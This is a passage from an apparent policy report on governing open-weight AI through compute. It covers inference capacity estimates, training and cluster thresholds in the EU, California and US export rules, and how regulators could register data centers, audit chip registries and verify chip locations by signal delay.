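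vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a page of instructions for serving that model, reports a test on eight of AMD's MI300X chips. They generated 915 tokens per second while handling up to 32 requests at once, or about 29 tokens per second for each. Mistral Medium 3.5 is a dense model with 128 billion weights. Large 4 needs less arithmetic for each token, but its requests use different experts, so the server has to read more weights from memory. These differences work in opposite directions, and the simplest course is to use the figure without adjustment.

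Two figures from Nvidia, which sells the chips, lead to higher estimates. Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Super* reports 1,388 tokens per second per B200 chip in a test with an agent workload. The model tested has about 12 billion active weights, so adjusting for Large 4's larger number of active weights gives about 320 tokens per second per chip. Nvidia also says that its GB200 system produces more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, at 40 tokens per second for each user, and that this is up to ten times the performance of the H200. A tenth of that figure is 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. A server with eight H200 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts if it uses as much power per chip as the H100 clusters described earlier, so at that rate it would produce about 5,000 tokens per second.

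A cluster of 750 chips, one possible threshold for a rule, contains 93 such servers with a few chips left over. In the table, each agent generates 29 tokens per second in the first row and 40 in the others.

| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per second, eight chips | Agents on eight chips | Agents on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's test of a dense model | 915 | 32 | about 3,000 |
| Nvidia's agent test, scaled to Large 4 | about 2,560 | 64 | about 6,000 |
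| Nvidia's claim for Large 3 on H200 chips | about 5,000 | 125 | about 11,600 |

The lowest estimate is the safest for H200 chips, but even that may be too high. Each request in vLLM's test had only 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, whereas an agent working on a large program may need to keep hundreds of thousands of tokens in memory. However, agents spend part of their time waiting for other software, so a server can support more agents than it can run at once.

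The number of chips becomes a worse guide to a cluster's capacity as chips improve. By Nvidia's figures, GB200 systems drawing a little under a megawatt, as much as 750 H200 chips, could serve Large 3 to more than 100,000 users at 40 tokens per second. Better models also reduce the cost of a given level of ability. Gomes cites an estimate by Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

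During training, chips have to exchange corrections constantly, so developers link them closely. Servers that each run a complete copy of a model don't need those links, so an operator could put 93 of them in 93 buildings or rent a few from each of several cloud companies. A rule that counts only chips linked together would cover a training run but miss these servers. To cover them too, the government would have to add up the chips that one customer controls, including rented ones, and the cloud companies would have to know who their customers are.

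In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI while people are using it, and finds that major cloud providers already use the basic technology for fifteen of them commercially. Fine-tuning does not remove the controls that a host applies outside the model, such as limits on a customer's use. Ansari adds that these controls work only if the host cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state running its own models.

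News.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that Mistral's license also requires anyone who offers Large 4 as a service to obtain a commercial license from the company. This gives Mistral some influence over legitimate hosts. But a group running thousands of agents for its own purposes is not selling a service, and may ignore the license anyway.

Heavy use of inference can also partly replace training. A user can have a model reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. He uses this example to illustrate why laws based on training compute are incomplete. The extra computation still requires hardware, so a user who applies these methods to many problems moves closer to the threshold of a rule based on chips.

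### Reinforcement learning and new models

Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning between previewing the model and releasing its weights. The company reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Three weeks of training can therefore considerably improve an existing model, and someone who downloads the weights could try to continue the training.

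Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral did not say how many of them it used in those last three weeks. If it used them all, the work took about 80,000 chip-days, which is an upper limit. The same work would take about 106 days on 750 of these chips, or about 27 years on eight. A group that wanted to improve a model at one narrow task would need much less computing, so a rule on large clusters might not cover its work.

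Reinforcement learning is also harder to divide among separate servers than serving a model, but easier than ordinary training. Separate servers can generate the model's many attempts at each task, but the developer then has to use the results to update the weights and send the new weights to every server. A rule that adds up all of a customer's chips, wherever they are, would cover most large projects of this kind.

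Training a new frontier model is the easiest activity to regulate with a rule on large clusters. Mistral needed thousands of recent chips to train a model that trailed at least five Chinese open models on Artificial Analysis's index in October. But the cost of training a model to a given standard is falling, so a cluster too small to produce a leading model today may later be large enough to produce one that matches today's leading models.

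### How far open models trail closed ones

Once a closed model can do something dangerous, a government may want to know how soon people will be able to download one that can do the same. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

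Neither figure reliably predicts when open models will reach a given ability. A general estimate combines abilities that may develop at different speeds, and developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. Mistral's results for Large 4 suggest that ordinary users may notice a larger difference between models than some benchmarks show. Large 4 tied with the leading open model on one coding index, but in a blind comparison human graders preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4's on 78 percent of prompts. The institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks, and a model that completes these in a test may still fail against an actively defended network.

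The lag can also be shorter for an attacker than for an honest customer. Tom's Hardware reports that the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber tasks, equal to the closed model Grok 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29, in part because they declined some of the tasks. Astra beat MiMo on one of the three tests, with 37 percent against 26, but scored zero on another, where MiMo reached 79. If the provider's safeguards hold, a closed model's superior ability is of little use to an attacker, and the best model available to them may already be an open one.

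Frontier ability takes longer to reach ordinary consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on a single high-end gaming card could match the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The practical lag could be longer, because small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Consumers get the ability when developers manage to put it into a much smaller model, not by running a compressed version of a large open one. Spider's Web points out that a typical gaming computer has 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory and a graphics card with less than that, far too little for any usable version of Large 4.

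### Which harms depend on scale

One copy of a model is enough when the harm lies in what a person can learn or make with its help. A desktop generating 15 tokens per second produces about 1.3 million tokens a day, more than its owner could read. A criminal who wants working malicious code or instructions for making a poison gains little from running a thousand copies.

Some harms that sound large also need little hardware. If a fraudulent message takes 500 tokens, the desktop can generate about 2,600 messages a day, and a server producing 915 tokens per second can generate 158,000 a day. A gang therefore does not need a large cluster to send personalized fraud to a whole city, though it would need more compute to keep up long conversations with everyone who answered.

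A large cluster matters most when the work must be done quickly. Suppose agents have to generate a billion tokens to find a serious flaw in a widely used program, and can divide the search among themselves. The desktop would take about two years, the single server almost two weeks, and 93 servers a little over three hours. The program's developers would have a good chance of finding and repairing the flaw within two years, but almost none within three hours. Speed also matters in an attack on thousands of companies at once, in which each agent must study a different network, and in an attempt to automate AI research with thousands of agents. These activities need hundreds of chips, unless the models come to need much less computation.

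A harm that at first requires a cluster may later be possible without one, because the results may be easy to copy. A group might need a cluster to find a flaw, but it could then publish a method for exploiting it, which anyone could use with one copy of a model or no model at all.

Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open models make control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, since people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies. The argument is correct for harms that need only one copy of a model. A rule on large clusters can affect those harms only while the developer is still training the model. A government can still act against harms that need thousands of agents after the model is published, provided it can find the chips and learn who is using them.

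## Choosing the threshold at which rules apply

A rule on large clusters or training runs needs a numerical threshold so that developers, cloud companies and chip sellers can tell whether it applies to them. Governments and researchers have based thresholds on four quantities: the computation used in a training run, the capacity of a cluster, the computing power a customer receives, and the size of the company developing the models. Thresholds based on these quantities cover different activities, and different people hold the records needed to check them.

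### The size of a training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts a training run of that size, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

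This kind of threshold is useful for open-weight models because duties can begin before release. But it covers little of what people do with a model afterward, since most fine-tuning and distillation fall far below it and running a model does not count.

Only the developer can directly measure the compute used in a training run. The AI Act's recitals, quoted by Pinsent Masons, say that training takes considerable planning, so developers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Outsiders can estimate the total compute if the developer publishes the number of weights and training tokens. The earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 percent below the EU threshold and leaves out reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the real total exceeds it.

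Developers also have to know which computation counts toward the threshold, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several difficulties. If a developer uses one model to write training material for another, the law has to specify whether the computation behind that material counts. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so the repeated work could count once or twice. If a model keeps learning while people use it, ordinary use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but expect US states to answer them differently and some developers to exploit the details to stay just under the threshold.

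Below the threshold, developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75 percent had specific safety fields in their descriptions, but only 21 percent referred to an acceptable-use policy. The most popular models among the 500 were no better documented than the rest.

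### The capacity of a cluster

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set separate thresholds for training runs and clusters. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the order's requirement that developers report plans for runs above 10²⁶ total operations. Companies also had to report clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Writers on the subject often confuse the total with the speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

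An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so a cluster at the 2023 threshold would contain about 101,000 of them. If the chips achieved 40 percent of peak speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The two thresholds are therefore reasonably consistent, since any cluster that had to be registered could train a reportable model in about a month.

The owner of a cluster knows how many chips it contains, and an inspector can check by counting them, without learning anything about the models. A capacity threshold covers inference as well as training. However, the 2023 order counted only machines in a single data center, so an owner who divided 200,000 H100s equally between two sites would have had no cluster to report. Regulators also can't tell from capacity who is using the chips, which could be ten thousand small businesses or one customer renting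 the whole cluster.

### The computing power one customer receives

A threshold can instead apply to the computing power that a provider sells to one customer or group of customers. The US Commerce Department took this approach in an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the rule, a chip seller needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in China or certain other countries.

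TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The chip can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which gives the same result. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a slightly more precise figure of 15,832. Export controls on individual chips start at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 for chips that also meet a further condition (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).

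At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100 chips exceed the threshold of 12 million, as do 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300s. A TPP limit therefore allows the same computing power as chips get faster, whereas a limit of 758 chips would allow more with each new generation. However, TPP does not measure a chip's memory or the speed of its connections, which both affect how well a cluster can train or serve a large model.

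If 758 H100s achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, their combined speed is:

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate they would take about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Under the European Commission's assumption of 50 percent, they would reach 10²⁵ in 309 days. A customer with slightly fewer chips could do the same work in slightly more time, so a limit on capacity mainly restricts how fast they can work. Based on the earlier estimate of its training compute, training GLM-5 on 758 H100s would take about nine months, not counting experiments and failed runs.

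Cloud providers know how many chips each customer rents because they bill for them, but it can be harder to establish who owns the customer. The 2026 rule also leaves a gap because it adds up chips only within one data center or across linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked data centers as including sites connected over a network that pool computing resources, divide up work or copy data so that they operate as one. A company training one model at several sites would probably have to link them in this way, but a company running separate agents would not, so it might rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers without reaching the threshold at any of them.

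Lawyers' summaries of the rule also leave some doubt about whether the limit applies to all restricted companies together or to each one separately. National Law Review refers to "companies", while Katten refers to a single company. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s from the same data center, they would have more than 12 million TPP together, but neither would alone. A regulator that wants to limit what one developer can train needs a limit for each company, while a combined limit is better suited to restricting a country's total access.

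### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to large companies instead of particular models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest a legislature could count only spending on compute.

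Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers have little to do with the properties of a single model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. US law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly and a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one product at a time because they take years to develop and manufacturers rarely do anything after approval that makes them more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles finance more than medicine.

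A company's accounts show what it spends, and legislators without technical training can understand them. A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an "affiliate" in a similar way.

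The greater difficulty with open-weight models is that a threshold based on research spending does not cover people who only use them. A company could run thousands of agents on a downloaded model without doing any AI research. Developers who produce a strong model cheaply, or who are based abroad and ignore the law, would also escape regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that for those models "we do not have any very good answer". They discuss this as a possible future, but publishing a model's weights immediately makes the model's abilities available to anyone.

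In California, developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations have additional duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Revenue is a weaker test than research spending, because a startup with billions of dollars from investors can train a frontier model before it has much revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million worth of computing. Legislators added the cost condition so that the bill would not cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

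### The thresholds compared

The lowest cap in the table comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to monitor clusters with the capacity of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. The last column assumes that chips train at 40 percent of their peak speed.

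| Rule | Status | Threshold | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run | 758 chips for 386 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations for a training run, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 758 chips for 10.6 years |
| US order of 2023, runs | Revoked | 10²⁶ operations | 758 chips for 10.6 years |
| US order of 2023, clusters | Revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second | About 101,000 chips |
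| US export rule of November 2026 | In force | 12 million TPP provided to restricted companies | 758 chips |
| Draft treaty, runs | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | 758 chips for 39 days |
| Draft treaty, clusters | Proposal | 16 H100s or equivalent | 16 chips |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Proposal | $1 billion a year on AI research and development | None |

The thresholds differ partly because crossing them has different consequences. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold has to evaluate it and reduce the risks, but can still publish the weights. Under the draft treaty, nobody could train a model above the threshold. By the earlier estimates, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are below the EU threshold but used about seven and ten times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

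The evidence for any particular threshold is weak. A draft of the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule claimed government experts agreed that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*. Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, say no published research shows that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at that threshold. They say most supporters of SB 1047 treated the number as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. The number was therefore a forecast of what those models would be able to do.

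### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, by improving its design, training data and training methods. Some researchers estimate that the computation needed falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before, and others estimate about a sixth. The highest estimates are between a sixteenth and a sixtieth. The table applies these rates for two years to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

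| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 107 days |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 26 hours |

At the slowest rate, a model that takes enough compute to cross California's threshold today would take just enough to cross the EU's in two years. At the 6-fold rate, it would fall well below the EU threshold but stay above the treaty's cap. At the 16-fold rate, a developer could train it while staying below all three limits. These differences also affect the export rule, because a customer with 758 H100s would need over a year in one case and about a day in another.

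The highest rates probably overstate what a developer could do alone. If an estimate compares scores on public tests, some of the apparent improvement may come from training for those tests. Developers can also save compute by using the outputs of stronger models, but only if someone else has already done a larger training run. Even so, the 6-fold estimate would make a fixed limit on training much weaker within two years.

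A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because leading developers keep using larger clusters. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. As chips improve, more companies can afford such a run. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this could spread a regulator's few technical experts across models that are no longer unusual.

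Whether a government should raise or lower the threshold depends on what it wants to control. If it wants to study the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If it is worried about a particular ability, such as finding serious software flaws without human help, it should lower the threshold as that ability takes less computation to produce. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and the 2024 document says the aim is to identify the most advanced models. This suggests that the EU threshold will rise, even though last year's dangerous abilities will need less computation.

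The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule included a threshold that could change without a new decision. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained on 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). This avoided restricting models when people could already download something better. But the rule measured power by training operations, so an open model that reached the same ability with less computation would not have changed the threshold. The administration's earlier draft also scheduled increases in the maximum size of approved foreign clusters, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in early 2027, which was meant to keep them about a year behind the largest clusters. A fixed schedule helps companies plan, but it depends on officials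 correctly predicting how fast the largest clusters will grow. The Commerce Department formally withdrew the January 2025 rule in November 2026.

### When the computation moves to inference

Total training computation becomes less informative when a model's ability depends on how much computation it uses to answer. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and the model did better on many tasks when it had more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

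Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari describes four ways a developer can obtain frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of inference. Open weights make the first three easier because someone else has already done the initial training. A law can partly address this by adding the computation used to train the original model to the developer's own. The January 2025 export rule counted later training toward the total, but it did not control closed models built on published weights if the additional training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

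If inference counted toward a model's total compute, every widely used model would eventually cross the threshold, including one that answers simple questions for millions of people. Nobody could calculate the total for an open-weight model, because nobody can count the copies. A threshold based on the capacity of a cluster, or a customer's share of it, at a given time avoids both problems. It covers a customer running thousands of agents on 758 H100s as well as one training a model on the same chips. Such a threshold still becomes less strict as models improve, because the same chips can do more useful work.

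### Basing rules on use

Some critics think regulators should look at how people use a model instead of how much compute it took to train. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that inexperienced teenagers driving small cars at 90 miles per hour are more dangerous than experienced drivers moving slowly through a city in large pickup trucks. Similarly, a small model that gives medical advice may cause more harm than a huge one that never leaves a research laboratory. Frazier and Reddie want developers to disclose more about their training data so that others can judge whether a model suits its intended use. For example, a model trained mainly on records from North American hospitals may be unreliable in a rural African clinic.

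This argument is convincing when the harm is a biased or inaccurate decision. An employer can use a small model to reject job applicants unfairly, and no threshold on training would prevent it. The argument is less convincing when a criminal downloads a model to attack computer networks. Fraud and hacking are already illegal, and a criminal will not file a description of the intended use. A government can punish the attacker if it catches them, but to make the attack harder, it has to act earlier on the model or the hardware.

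Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on a few developers, because they apply to many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. They think its broad definition of a decision could have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have read the bill more narrowly, but the business could not have been sure in advance.

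Defenders of compute thresholds can accept that computation does not measure harm, because a threshold can serve to select a small number of models or customers for closer examination of abilities, safeguards and uses. The EU threshold works partly in this way. A provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that its model does not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). When the Commission considers designating a model below the threshold, it weighs factors such as the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). Frazier and Reddie themselves accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and uses. Ansari likewise considers thresholds useful for screening models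 but insufficient as regulation on their own.

That defense is weaker if crossing the threshold leads directly to a ban or a license requirement. Someone examines a model above the EU threshold before deciding whether it is dangerous. Under the draft treaty, a developer could not train a model above the cap, so no one could examine it, and a badly chosen cap would stop harmless work too. The US export rule falls between these two, because officials consider each license application individually.

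### Signs that a threshold is wrong

A regulator can test a sample of models trained with slightly less computation than the threshold. The tests should include fine-tuned versions and give the models plenty of time to reason, since an attacker would do the same. The threshold is too high if these models perform dangerous tasks about as well as models above it, and too low if most models above it have no worrying abilities.

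The EU's procedures could produce similar evidence. The threshold is too low if providers regularly succeed in showing that their models pose no systemic risk, and too high if the Commission often has to designate models below it. These numbers are useful only if the Commission examines models on both sides of the threshold with equal care, because a small office that never looks below it will find no models to designate.

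Customers' behavior is another source of evidence. One company renting 740 H100s may need that many, but if dozens rent between 700 and 757, they are probably sizing their orders around the export rule, and officials should find out whether some of them have the same owner. If many reported training totals fell just below 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be a reason to check how developers count failed runs and training material generated by other models.

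A regulator also needs the authority to change the threshold once it has this evidence. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a form of secondary legislation called a delegated act. California's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, according to Goodwin, but the legislature has to adopt them. This gives elected representatives more control over the law's scope, but a threshold could stay in place after officials know it is wrong.

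If only developers above the threshold must report, officials learn little about the models just below it. Officials could require basic reports at a lower threshold without imposing the other duties there. Under the draft treaty, for example, developers could train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but governments would monitor the runs.

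## Finding clusters and checking who uses them and for what

A threshold is of little use until officials can find the clusters above it and learn who is using them. They can do this in four steps. Different companies keep the records for each step, and officials need an independent way to detect false records.

| Step | Record | Who keeps it | How officials check it | Sign of a false record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
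| Register the site | Address, operator, number of AI chips, power supply | Data-center operator | Compare it with permits, chip sales and satellite images | A large building or delivery that is missing from the register |
| Account for the chips | Serial number, owner and location of each chip | Chipmaker, then each owner | Inspect a random sample, or measure signal delay | Chips that are missing or stop answering |
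| Identify the customers | Owners, managers, purpose, chips rented | Cloud provider or reseller | Compare it with company registers, payments and blacklists | Another company pays the bills or uses the chips |
| Check the workload | Chip-hours, network traffic, power use | Cloud provider | Compare the pattern of use with the stated purpose | A "chatbot service" that behaves like a training run |

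### Registering the site

A data center's operator can supply most of the first record, since it has the building permit and the electricity contract. Finding operators who do not register is harder.

Construction is the earliest sign of a new cluster. By November 2026, Malaysia had approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Officials therefore knew about the other 62 before they opened. But a permit does not show whether a building will hold AI chips or ordinary servers.

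Satellite images can reveal large buildings that have no permit, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that infrared images can pick up the heat of an undeclared data center. These methods work best on the largest sites and could easily miss a cluster of 758 H100 chips, which is enough to exceed the threshold in the US export rule.

Chip sales are better evidence for clusters of that size. If manufacturers have delivered 50,000 AI chips to a country and its registered sites hold 35,000, officials should look for the other 15,000. Some may be in warehouses or too old to use. According to the same paper, customs data analysis is ready for use because it can identify countries that restricted chips pass through on their way elsewhere. But sales records reliably identify only the first buyer. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200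 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

Malaysia plans to require some of these records by law. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centers would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processing units (GPUs) the companies import, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also have to disclose how much electricity they use. The Digital Ministry expected to introduce a bill in Parliament in 2027, The Straits Times reports in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

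The law would fill a gap in Malaysia's rules. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country but no license to bring them in, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If officials don't know how many chips arrived, they cannot work out how many should still be there.

Johari later said the duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls. That may satisfy the US government, but the figures would leave out clusters of Huawei chips, which can run GLM-5. To know about all large AI clusters, a government would have to count chips from every manufacturer.

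Power use is only a rough check on the number of chips. Malaysian data centers were using less than half of their declared electricity demand in November 2025 (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*). Officials suspected that some developers had applied for power speculatively. A site that uses much less power than it declared has therefore not necessarily sold its chips.

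### Accounting for the chips

Johari, the Malaysian minister, acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. A register that recorded only the number of imported chips would still have counted the exported GPUs as being in Malaysia. Johari did not say whether the new law would require serial numbers or allow inspections.

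A registry of individual chips would start at the factory, and each owner would have to report when a chip was sold, moved or destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so new chips would enter the registry at few sites.

An inspector can test the registry without counting every chip. Suppose a site claims to hold 5,000 chips but has secretly sold 500. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

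1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

The inspector has to pick chips to check from the registry's list, because a sample taken from the racks can't include missing chips. Smaller thefts are harder to catch. If the site had sold only 50 chips, the same inspection would have a 26 percent chance of discovering that any were missing, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to be confident of detecting the loss.

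Inspections take a lot of labor, and an owner can move chips between visits. A remote test can run much more often.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The test needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server checks the signature. The signature identifies the chip. The response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

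maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the registry lists a chip as being in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a server in neighboring Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending it a request. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the chip can be at most 600 kilometers away. It is therefore not in China, since even Hainan, the island province in the country's far south, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometers, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

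A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, a range that includes most of China, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network. Officials would have to repeat the test or send an inspector.

Chips near a border are harder to locate. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city in under 0.9 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. More servers in different directions would help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Investigating suspicious results would also require staff.

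A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem close by relaying messages through a computer in Singapore, because the relay only adds delay. Copying the chip's secret key to a computer in Singapore would work, but extracting the key is difficult. The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip, since a cluster can train or run a model without contacting a landmark server. A registered chip that stops responding should therefore prompt an inspection.

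### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

The US Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

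The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Act was not yet law on December 1, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording for the final bill. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions.

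The bill would accept inspections, sworn statements by companies or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Sworn statements are the weakest of these because a smuggler's shell company could sign a false one. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says smugglers often use a shell company that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest option.

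In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas specialized AI cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. When the software was in development, an Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor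 smuggling*. Installation was optional at that time.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that collects data on the customer's servers and sends it to Nvidia. The tool works with the H100's generation of chips and the two that followed, but it offers cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the newer two. This limit is a choice in the product's design, since researchers have demonstrated the delay method with signed replies from H100s.

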